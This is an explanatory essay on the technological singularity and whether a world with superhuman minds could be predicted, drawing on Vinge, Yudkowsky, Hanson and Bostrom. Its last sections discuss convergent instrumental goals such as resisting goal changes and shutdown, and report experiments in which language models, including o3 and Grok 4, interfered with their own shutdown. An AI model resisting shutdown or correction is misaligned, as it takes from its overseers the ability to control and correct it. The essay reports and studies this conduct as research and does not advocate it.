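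A careful definition settles what people are talking about, but to find out whether they take it in stride, a pollster would also need to ask what they are picturing. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC poll. Truck drivers were among the audiences Yudkowsky listed in 1999. Theusch could clearly picture a future in which self-driving trucks run up and down Interstate 35 at all hours and take his job. On the larger danger, he brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill everybody, and added, "I don't know where it's going to land."

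## Why would a future with ultraintelligence be unimaginable?

Vernor Vinge first encountered this problem as a writer. In the 1960s he tried to sell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence, and the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can make a character richer or taller than himself just by saying so, but to make her more intelligent, he has to think of the clever things she says and does, so he is limited by his own intelligence.

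Vinge came to believe that the whole genre was in this position. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, then wrote a column about it for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and it is the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He said that writers who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible to readers.

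Vinge (1993) gave his fullest statement a decade later, in *The Singularity*. He described "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once been able to put godlike minds millions of years away, but now they felt an "opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations soon ended in the unknowable. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after it arrived. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point".

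In his fiction, Vinge avoided having to imagine a future with ultraintelligence by changing the laws of nature. Part of the galaxy is a "Slow Zone", where technology levels off after a few hundred years and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". This let him write about ordinary humans in the far future whose lives readers can follow.

The writers' trouble is some evidence for the event horizon claim, but a story needs much more detail than a forecast does. A novelist has to know what a superhuman character would say in a conversation. A forecaster who can't predict that could still know something useful about how such a being would affect the price of electricity.

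### *Staring into the Singularity*

Yudkowsky turned Vinge's wall into a doctrine when he was seventeen. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page, *Staring into the Singularity*, meant to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". It would also explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile and urge readers to get there as fast as possible.

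Vinge had offered analogies, but Yudkowsky had a definition of smartness, which he quoted to a doubter on a mailing list that December. He wrote that smartness is the measure of what you see as obvious, what you see as obvious in retrospect, what you can invent and what you can comprehend. All four depend on what he called semantic primitives, the ideas that a mind takes in whole and thinks with by fitting them together into larger structures.

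A child learning to read, for example, assembles words letter by letter. An adult sees each word at once and assembles sentences, so what the child had to build has become a basic unit for the adult. Yudkowsky imagined a whole mind changing this way at once, which he called a Perceptual Transcend. Everything the mind could once comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything it could once invent becomes obvious. A mind one such step above ours would perceive all human knowledge in a single flash, as we perceive a picture, and would build its thoughts from pieces that size. Human brains could only simulate those pieces, and doing so would take billions of years.

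This improves on the analogies because it explains how the minds would differ, but the difference it describes is one of size. An adult can spell out a word for a child, and a Power could presumably spell out some of its smaller thoughts for us. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether qualitatively new kinds of thought would appear, and that he had invented the Perceptual Transcend in about thirty seconds. The doubter suspected that ability might level off at some universal point.

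His definition also likens the difference between inventing something and comprehending it to the difference between P and NP, which weakens his case. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, and NP is the class where it can at least check a proposed answer quickly. A huge sudoku may take ages to solve, for example, but checking a completed grid is easy. If Powers are ahead of us in this way, they will find answers that no human would ever have found, but we will be able to see that the answers are right. We would then be able to comprehend their world once it existed, even though we couldn't have imagined it beforehand.

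In the same message, Yudkowsky confidently predicted that these minds would question all their goals, look for an objective meaning of life, and therefore be ethical and not "knock us off". This prediction contradicts his claim that such minds are incomprehensible. By 1998 he was more willing to speculate, and in *Singularity Analysis* he offered "a series of educated guesses" about life after the Singularity (Yudkowsky, 1998). He later rejected the event horizon claim outright.

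Neither he nor Vinge argues for the claim step by step. Their writings contain at least four separate arguments for it, and these don't all lead to the same conclusion.

### Foreseeing a cleverer mind's choices

Campbell's objection to Vinge's story becomes a general argument if we replace the author with a forecaster.

1. To foresee what a mind will choose, you must be able to work out the choice yourself.
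2. An ultraintelligent machine will make choices that no human could work out.
3. Therefore no human can foresee what an ultraintelligent machine will choose.

Chess shows why it is attractive to think that a future with ultraintelligence would be unimaginable. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could have predicted each of Deep Blue's moves could have beaten Kasparov by playing them.

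The first premise is too strong, though. When a grandmaster's queen is under attack, a beginner can often guess that the grandmaster will move it. People also predict choices from habit. A pharmacist may know what a certain doctor will prescribe without being able to make the diagnosis. The premise is most plausible for brilliant choices, which a weaker player would not have considered.

Even if both premises are true, they mainly show that the machine's choices are unpredictable. A typical chess position has thirty or forty legal moves, and the beginner can imagine every one of them. Life has no list of legal moves, so an ultraintelligent machine might do something that had never occurred to anyone, and that action would have been unimaginable as well as unpredictable. But people might still be able to understand it, just as club players enjoy books of annotated games because they can understand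 moves they would never have found.

The argument is also only about actions, not their results. Suppose a beginner plays a grandmaster, and the game could go in a thousand ways that seem equally likely to him, so he gives each a probability of 0.1%. If he loses in 990 of them, he should be 99% sure of losing. His ignorance of the moves would make the result uncertain only if different moves led to different results, and neither premise is about the results of the choices.

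The premises also give no reason to be confident about the result. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster expects to lose because he knows the grandmaster wants to win. Someone who had no idea what an ultraintelligent machine wanted would lack that basis for confidence.

### Dogs, rabbits and goldfish

Vinge relied most on the comparison with animals, which is also the only one of the four arguments that aims directly at incomprehensibility.

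1. Animals understand almost nothing about human affairs, and nobody could teach them.
2. Posthumans will surpass humans as far, and in the same way, as humans surpass animals.
3. Therefore humans will understand almost nothing about posthuman affairs, and nobody could teach us.

Finney doubted the first premise because butterflies and lice cope with people rather well. The second premise is even weaker. Vinge defended it by comparing how quickly animals, humans and machines can try things out. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations faster still, and Vinge concluded that this would take us into a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

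But a few pages later Vinge gave a good reason to doubt that speed is enough. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, which would be something more. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, so a machine that only runs our kind of simulation faster would not differ from us in the way we differ from dogs. The analogy requires strong superhumanity, and he found it "hard to say precisely" what that would be like.

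The example of the fast dog shows that speed can't close at least one gap between minds. It doesn't show that there is another such gap between humans and a greater intelligence, which the argument was supposed to prove.

The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of animal. Vinge mentioned rabbits, robins, chimpanzees and dogs in the essay, and goldfish in 1998. A chimpanzee can follow a fair amount of what its keeper does, while a goldfish probably follows almost none of it. And no animal seems to know that there is something it doesn't understand. A dog has no idea that mortgages exist, whereas people have had a word for ultraintelligent machines since 1965 and have argued about them ever since.

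Hanson made a similar point in 1998, arguing that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only some considerations that led him to the opposite intuition.

One can even draw predictions from the analogy. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge answered that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit can use a person. He may well have been right, but his answer is a definite claim about how posthumans will treat us.

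### Models of a human world

Vinge called the Singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded". His reason seems to have been something like this:

1. We built our models of economies, wars and politics from cases in which the cleverest agents were human.
2. A model becomes unreliable outside the conditions in which people built and tested it.
3. After the Singularity, the cleverest agents will not be human.
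4. Therefore our models will be unreliable after the Singularity.

Economists, for example, normally assume that a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. If an employer could copy a skilled worker in a minute, wage forecasts based on this assumption would be badly wrong.

This makes the future harder to predict, but how much harder depends on how many of our models the first premise covers. It doesn't cover physics, because the speed of light and the conservation of energy don't depend on anyone's intelligence. Vinge himself, replying to another commentator in 1998, did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers. Some models of behaviour also apply to a wide range of minds. Biologists use game theory to study fights between spiders, and political scientists use it to study arms races. Applying it to ultraintelligent machines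 would still be an extrapolation, so a forecaster should be less confident, but forecasting would still be possible. In 1994, Hanson used ordinary supply and demand to work out some consequences of copying workers.

The argument also undermines one of Vinge's own forecasts. He expected progress to become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, and he based this on the steady improvement of computer hardware and the history of evolution. If we must discard all such old models at the Singularity, we lose our reason to expect runaway progress to continue afterward.

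Vinge also had a more troubling version in mind, in which basic concepts fail. In *Technological Singularity*, a shorter text of the same essay, Vinge (1993) wrote that the Singularity "contradicts our most deeply held notions of being". He gave an example from computing in the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues. Engineers were designing distributed systems, which spread their work over many machines and had constantly changing processes. Vinge imagined scaling up such a system until some of its processes were as capable as a person, and foresaw "weird things being done to the notion of persistent identity".

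Forecasters usually want to know who will be rich, who will be in charge and who will survive. If nobody in the posthuman world remains the same individual from one hour to the next, those questions have no answers, and forecasters can't even list the possibilities properly. That would make the future unimaginable as well as unpredictable, although Vinge had imagined it, at least in outline.

### People of the past

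The learned monk of 1400, who could refer to a telephone but not picture one, suggests another argument.

1. People in the past could not have imagined our world in any detail.
2. Ultraintelligence will change the world at least as much as the centuries between them and us did.
3. Therefore we cannot imagine in any detail the world that follows ultraintelligence.

In September 1998 Yudkowsky used a version of this argument on Hanson. He asked whether Hanson would accept that in a million or a billion years the world would be as unknowable to us as if it had gone through a Singularity. Someone who agrees has conceded that such a future is possible, and is only insisting that it arrive at a comfortable speed. Vinge had made a similar claim in 1993, that developments people expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

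This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an unimaginable future is absurd, but the argument hardly depends on ultraintelligence. If six centuries of ordinary human progress produced a world the monk could not have imagined, another six might produce one that we cannot imagine, even without a superhuman machine.

Vinge thought the human mind was flexible enough to adapt to earlier technological horizons, but that the coming change would very likely be greater in kind. No earlier change is an example of this, because people always adapted. The comparison with the past therefore gives good reason to call the future unimaginable, but it does not support the stronger conclusion Vinge wanted, that the future is incomprehensible.

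It also underrates what people in the past could imagine. In the thirteenth century, the English friar Roger Bacon described ships without rowers, carriages that no animal pulled, and a flying machine with artificial wings. He imagined fairly well what the machines would do, but missed nearly everything about how people would live with them, including driving tests, traffic jams and duty-free shops.

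### The black hole

In his 1983 column, Vinge called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This comparison has probably persuaded more people than any of the arguments.

A black hole forms when a massive star collapses and its gravity becomes so strong that light can't escape. The Long Now Foundation distinguishes the event horizon, where light and everything else disappears from outside view, from the singularity, the extremely dense region at the centre. At the singularity, the theory that describes black holes stops working and, in the physicist Stephen Hawking's words, "our ability to predict the future would break down".

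Vinge took the word "singularity" from the physics of black holes, where it refers to the centre. In his 1998 replies, he said that the idea of a wall or "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted to convey. He then traced the term through general relativity back to mathematics, where it means a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. The function 1/*x*, for instance, behaves well until *x* reaches zero. On this reading the metaphor is quite modest. Most physicists conclude that general relativity is incomplete and look for a better theory, rather than deciding that the centre of a black hole is beyond human understanding.

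The horizon is a worse comparison. According to general relativity, no signal can ever come out from behind it, and people who picture the future this way may feel that some law forbids them to know about it. But no signals reach us from next Tuesday either, and we forecast next Tuesday by reasoning from causes. Someone outside a black hole can also find out its mass, its spin and its electric charge. If the analogy showed anything, it would be that a few large facts remain available when the details are lost. (Some subscribers to the Extropians list added that our horizon would recede as we became cleverer.)

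A third misunderstanding is that a singularity must involve something infinite. *Staring into the Singularity* encouraged this idea with a scenario in which computers take over making computers faster. Their first doubling of speed takes two years. They are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which computing power is infinite.

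Hanson objected that doubling times had not shortened in step with the number of people researching computer hardware. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. Vinge had never claimed that anything would become infinite. He thought the implication of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity", and said he liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, apart from its religious associations.

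### The claim that Vinge defended in 1998

Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea critically. He therefore invited thirty-four people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list followed.

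In earlier conversations, the objection Vinge had heard most often was that nobody could build a machine equal to a human. This time, it was that he had no grounds for calling superhumans unknowable. Vinge reduced his position to a mild form with two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He considered this mild form "still very credible", though his intuition still favoured the strong form.

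This is far from "completely unknowable". Quantum mechanics is harder to understand than the steam engine, but physicists understand it well enough to design lasers. Vinge also said that a more level-headed view of superhumans seemed increasingly plausible to him. On this view, the conscious part of such a creature might be no smarter than a person, but might make decisions using extraordinarily good intuitions, supplied by vast processing it was not aware of. Human consciousness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind, so this would be an extension of our own condition, and he called it "fairly imaginable".

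He admitted to enjoying such speculation, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". He added that if the transition turned out to be slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death. He thought the most likely outcome was a very fast transition through finely distributed computer systems, and the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their software.

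Hanson's two complaints concerned different versions of the claim. He had already objected that the word "unknowable" was a "mental block" that stopped intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. Many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them in turn. He cited the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who had compared the use of the word to Christians ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". Vinge replied that he liked to speculate himself, but he did not rebuke his fans.

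Hanson then found the two-point summary too general. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote on the list. By "singularity", Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson had wanted to test a more specific claim, such as that faster processors would bring much faster progress. He had pointed out that economic growth sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of ever faster computers had hardly affected it. But Vinge was not defending his opinions about when the Singularity would come or how fast things would change afterwards as part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on them.

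Hanson was a little unfair, because the second point does make a claim. A big change could be perfectly understandable, but Vinge expected this one not to be. However, he gave no way to measure how understandable an advance is, so it is hard to think of any discovery that would have counted against him. The mild form also leaves open which parts of a posthuman world people could understand, and Vinge was as willing as anyone to guess. In one reply, he considered whether superintelligences might leave the Earth alone because they preferred the higher data rates on the surface of a neutron star.

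## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than ours?

Hal Finney answered the insect analogy by arguing that ignorance of a greater mind can be partial. Insects probably don't understand anything in our sense of the word, so it proves little that they don't understand people. But evolution has given them a working model of the world, and Finney asked how accurate that model is about humans on the few points it covers. A butterfly's model covers flowers, hunger, and large animals to avoid. People are large animals, and some of them catch butterflies, so the model is right about people on that point. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done even better, living off humans for thousands of years without any idea of human society.

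Finney concluded that humans might predict some of what posthumans do, in the terms our own models use, even if we could not imagine most of posthuman mental life. He thought Hanson's reasoning about selection and evolution might be an example.

Insects' models developed over millions of years as insects with worse models died, and nobody will have had that sort of practice with posthumans. Cockroaches are also a biased sample, because they are among the insects that did well. The Rocky Mountain locust once swarmed in its trillions over the American West but was extinct soon after 1900, probably because farmers ploughed the valleys where it laid its eggs. A locust's model could not represent a plough. A lesser mind can therefore get some things right about a greater one, but they may not be the things the lesser mind's survival depends on.

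### Equal odds on everything

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who commented in Hanson's symposium, thought it ridiculous to claim that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by superhuman machines. A useful prediction only has to give some outcomes better odds than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. If the posthuman future were completely unpredictable in Nielsen's sense, we would have to give every possible future the same probability.

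A completely ignorant forecaster has no consistent way to assign equal probabilities to outcomes, because the results depend on how the outcomes are listed. Someone who divides the future into "humans survive" and "humans die out" would give survival 50%. Someone who divides it into "humans survive on Earth", "humans survive only elsewhere" and "humans die out" would give it 67%. Choosing between these lists requires some opinion about how the world works, which a completely ignorant forecaster doesn't have. Mitchell Porter made fun of the problem in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues. He announced that he had discovered what would happen at the Singularity "by the expedient of listing various possibilities and flipping a coin", and that the result confirmed that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans.

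Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in philosophy, separated the claim that the future is unpredictable from two claims that often accompanied it: that superintelligence will exist and that progress will become extremely fast. He thought both could be true while the future remained partly predictable. He wrote that unpredictability was a very strong claim because it means that nobody can know about the world after the Singularity, not just that we know little about it now.

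Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that people could predict what the world would become from the values of whoever built the superintelligence. Its advanced technology would let it arrange matter however it liked, and it would not change its most fundamental values, so the world would end up in the arrangement those values ranked highest. In principle, that might be the arrangement with the most park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build a superintelligence with that goal.

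The argument depends on Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence would share its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. He later thought such a mistake would be hard to avoid, and he spends much of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) explaining why. If his later view is right, a forecaster can predict little about a superintelligence from what its makers want.

Bostrom also accepted that a correct prediction can leave something out. If we foresaw that the universe would end up full of the most intense pleasure possible, we still wouldn't know what that pleasure felt like. He agreed that posthumans could, in this sense, be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

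### Three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky had abandoned the claim of "utter incomprehensibility" he made at seventeen. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had helped to found, published a post in which he divided thinking about the Singularity into three schools (MIRI, 2007). Each has a fairly modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
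|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark |
| Event Horizon | Minds beyond the human will make the future far weirder than most science fiction | The future after their creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
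| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | The process runs away and quickly produces superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three ideas of the Singularity together into "Singularity paste". Their core claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might use Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to forecast the computers of 2099. This means predicting what minds smarter than his own will do, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that those minds will improve computers no faster than people did, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

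The table is slightly unfair to Vinge. His milder claim in 1998, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable", is closer to the core version. But the strong version was popular, and it relies on an argument about chess that Yudkowsky soon refuted.

### Kasparov's next move

In 2008 Yudkowsky described cases in which people can't predict any of the steps someone will take but can predict the outcome. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't tell which way she will go at each junction, but you are sure that you will arrive at the airport. You would be just as sure if she lived across town and had to take completely different roads.

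Yudkowsky then imagined Garry Kasparov playing Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. To predict either man's next move, he could only look for the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same guess for both. He concluded that believing Kasparov was better meant expecting the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

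An entry on Arbital, a website about making advanced AI safe, uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for our state of mind when we think about an agent smarter than ourselves. We become less confident that we can predict its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome.

The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess puts numbers on the confidence. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

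1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 400 points this gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For 800 points it gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Someone who has never learned how the pieces move can therefore look up two ratings 800 points apart and expect the stronger player to take about 99 points from a hundred games.

A belief about the result of a chess game need not be built up from beliefs about the moves, as Arbital's thought experiment shows. On each turn, you give every legal move a probability of being the one Deep Blue will choose. A second machine, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. On any given turn, you assign the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. Suppose 5% of your probability on each turn goes to moves that are really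 blunders. Deep Blue makes hardly any blunders, but over forty turns RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one, because 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.87.

If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, its search has probably found a strength in the move that you missed, so your prospects are worse than you thought. If RandomBlue plays such a move, it has probably picked a bad one by chance, and your prospects are better. You can hold these different beliefs while assigning both machines the same move probabilities only because you can't work out everything those probabilities imply.

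Some readers of the 2008 essays doubted that any of this had much to do with intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path among the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. The pinball differs from Kasparov's chess because the odds at each bumper are enough to predict where the ball ends up. Choosing left or right by lottery, with those odds, would still bring the ball down, but choosing Kasparov's moves by lottery would not win his games.

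Another reader gave an example that is harder to dismiss. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather. The reader argued that every control system works this way and that there is nothing strange about it. This makes Vingean uncertainty somewhat less mysterious, but it also strengthens the case against the event horizon claim. We can predict a thermostat's results better than its actions, so our inability to foresee a superhuman mind's actions doesn't by itself show that the results are unknowable.

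### Unknown rules and an unknown goal

Outside chess, a machine may have options that nobody has listed and a goal that nobody knows.

The first difficulty is that we may not be able to imagine everything a smarter mind might do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls such an agent cognitively uncontainable. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice only within the game, because the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the board. A machine that was uncontainable in the real world might do the equivalent, but the result needn't be any harder to predict, because if we know the machine's goal, options we haven't thought of only give it more ways to succeed.

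Not knowing a mind's goal is a much more serious obstacle to prediction. A passenger who woke up in a stranger's car could trust the driver's skill completely and still not know where she would end up.

We also need a way to know that the machine is stronger. Elo ratings are based on past games. According to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, Kasparov won his first match against the program 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch a year later, so anyone who assumed in 1996 that the machine was superhuman would have predicted the wrong winner. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human by definition, but we would still have to find out whether a particular machine meets that definition. A machine that is superhuman at mathematics may be ordinary at war. Some tasks also leave no room for superhuman skill. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even the smartest opponent imaginable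 could only draw with her.

Even the designers who choose a machine's goal can't always predict its actions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided, and then considers programs that build their own successors. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed the problem of reasoning about such successors, under the name "Vingean reflection", among four to solve before people could design highly reliable agents. Because a program can't foresee its successor's actions, it can't check them one at a time. It would have to prove something general, such as that the successor will take an action only after proving that the action serves the goal. The program must then trust whatever the successor proves. But a theorem published by the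 logician Martin Löb in 1955 implies that a consistent system of ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. The program therefore can't rely on such a proof, which would be the obvious way to justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does.

### What physics rules out

Nielsen recommended that forecasters start by using physics to rule out possibilities. Einstein's theory of relativity, for instance, implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so even a dominant machine will very probably face communication delays. He thought that known laws imply other limits we haven't noticed yet. Physicists noticed only in 1982 that no device can copy unknown quantum states, though they proved it from facts available since the 1920s.

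The energy needed for computing sets another limit. However intelligent a machine is, it could not feasibly unlock a message by trying every possible 256-bit key. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. There are about 10⁷⁷ keys, so if each attempt erases just one bit, the search needs about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. That is more energy than two trillion stars like the Sun will radiate in their lifetimes.

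However, a machine might read the message some other way. In 1973 Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed that a computer can in principle work without erasing anything. In 1996 Lov Grover found a method by which a quantum computer could search the keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. Performed one after another at a trillion steps a second, these would still take hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe, so the conclusion stands, but the argument about energy no longer supports it. A clever machine would look for a flaw in the cipher or talk somebody into revealing the key, rather than try every key. Physics can rule out a particular method, but to predict that the machine can't read the message, a forecaster must also assume that no better method exists.

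Vinge made a more sweeping objection in his reply to another commentator, the physicist Gregory Benford. He wrote that some of the things we regard as immutable barriers may be misconceptions. He had once suggested that superhumans could achieve any goal that a human can state, provided success can be measured. But he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain.

Other limits are hard to get around but exclude very little. Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000) that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if all its mass is available as energy for computing. The largest supercomputers perform around 10¹⁸, so forecasters can infer almost nothing about a machine from Lloyd's limit alone.

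Anders Sandberg, who also commented in the symposium, studied Jupiter brains in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), which considers how size, heat and signal delays constrain each other. Jupiter is about 140,000 kilometres across, so light takes 0.47 seconds to cross it, long enough for a component running at a billion steps a second to take 470 million steps. A brain this size could hardly consult all its parts before each thought, and might have to work more like many thinkers exchanging messages than a single thinker. A mind that needed quicker answers could be smaller, so we can use physics to predict the delays that come with a given size, but not what size a mind would choose.

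There are also limits on what a superhuman mind could predict. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the discs, and nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than that. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes the general point that beyond a certain distance into the future, errors swamp the forecast and more computing power doesn't help. These limits would be little help to anyone opposing such a mind, because it could adjust its actions as events unfolded. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path twelve bounces ahead, but she can keep it in play for a long time by correcting its course with the flippers.

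### Competition

Hanson thought economics would still apply because much of it doesn't depend on what goes on inside anyone's head. His 1994 essay on uploads illustrates this with an argument about wages. Suppose running a copy of a skilled programmer costs $10,000 a year and firms pay programmers $100,000. Anyone can make a profit by producing another copy, so the number of copies grows and the wage falls. It stops falling near $10,000, because below that a copy can't pay for its own hardware. This holds however smart the programmers are, provided that many people are free to make copies and the copies are willing to work.

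In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson applied similar reasoning to space. Some colonists leaving a star system might use most of their resources to live well, while others use nearly everything to send out more ships, faster. After many generations, descendants of the second group will occupy the frontier, even if they started as a tiny minority. A forecaster can predict this without being able to understand the colonists' thinking.

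In the 1998 posts, the programmer Damien Sullivan noted that we already live with something like superhuman minds. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, and a chief executive makes decisions based on more processing than any human could do alone. An economist can still predict that an aircraft maker will raise its prices if metal becomes expensive, so a predictor doesn't need a mind as large as the thing it predicts. But companies consist of people who want salaries and promotions, so the example doesn't show that the same economics would hold for minds that want something else.

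The best objection to Hanson is that there may be no competition. If a single machine controls everything, it can pay whatever wages it likes and forbid anyone to race for the frontier. Bostrom called such a power a "singleton". In his symposium comment, he accepted that economics would help predict how several competing superintelligences would behave, but suspected there might be only one. Yudkowsky went further and asked whether superhuman agents would have conflicting goals or limited resources.

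Sandberg doubted that anyone would get so far ahead. A technology would give its owner that sort of dominance only if no rival could stop it or hide from it, and if the owner was able and willing to detect and prevent every competing project. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945 and still failed to stop others from getting them. Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, added that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms. When Benford suggested something similar, Vinge replied that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. Which side is right depends on how fast the lead machine improves. If it is a few months ahead and improves gradually, Sandberg's precedent is a good one and Hanson's economics should apply, but if it can do a century's research in those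 months, the precedent is of little use.

### Goals that serve almost any purpose

People may be able to guess a machine's intermediate goals without knowing its final goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine. If they saw superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables were an efficient way to carry electricity, without knowing what the electricity was for.

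The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed this thought in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom did so in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A capable agent tends to do things that make it more likely to achieve its goal.
2. Staying in operation, keeping its present goal, gaining resources and becoming more intelligent make almost any goal more achievable.
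3. Therefore a capable agent with almost any goal will tend to do these things.

People call these convergent instrumental goals because agents with very different final goals converge on them as means. The least obvious of them is keeping one's present goal. A machine that wants to win at chess will resist an engineer who proposes to make it want draws, because it would then win fewer games.

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, a machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, being switched off comes first one time in ten, so the machine does better by staying on the other nine times. The share of goals that favour being switched off shrinks as a running machine can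 reach more outcomes.

Engineers try to give a machine particular goals rather than random ones, and a machine whose only goal is to finish a crossword by noon has little use for vast resources. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed random goals for the sake of argument and still found less convergence than Bostrom had claimed. Random desires favoured choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more options open, but showed no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. Whether survival helps depends on what the agent can do if it survives, so a forecaster has to know something about the agent's situation to tell.

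In 2025 researchers looked for such behaviour in language models, which were not superhuman. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the models that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, and the interference stopped. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later reported that some newer models, including xAI's Grok 4, interfered even when clearly told not to.

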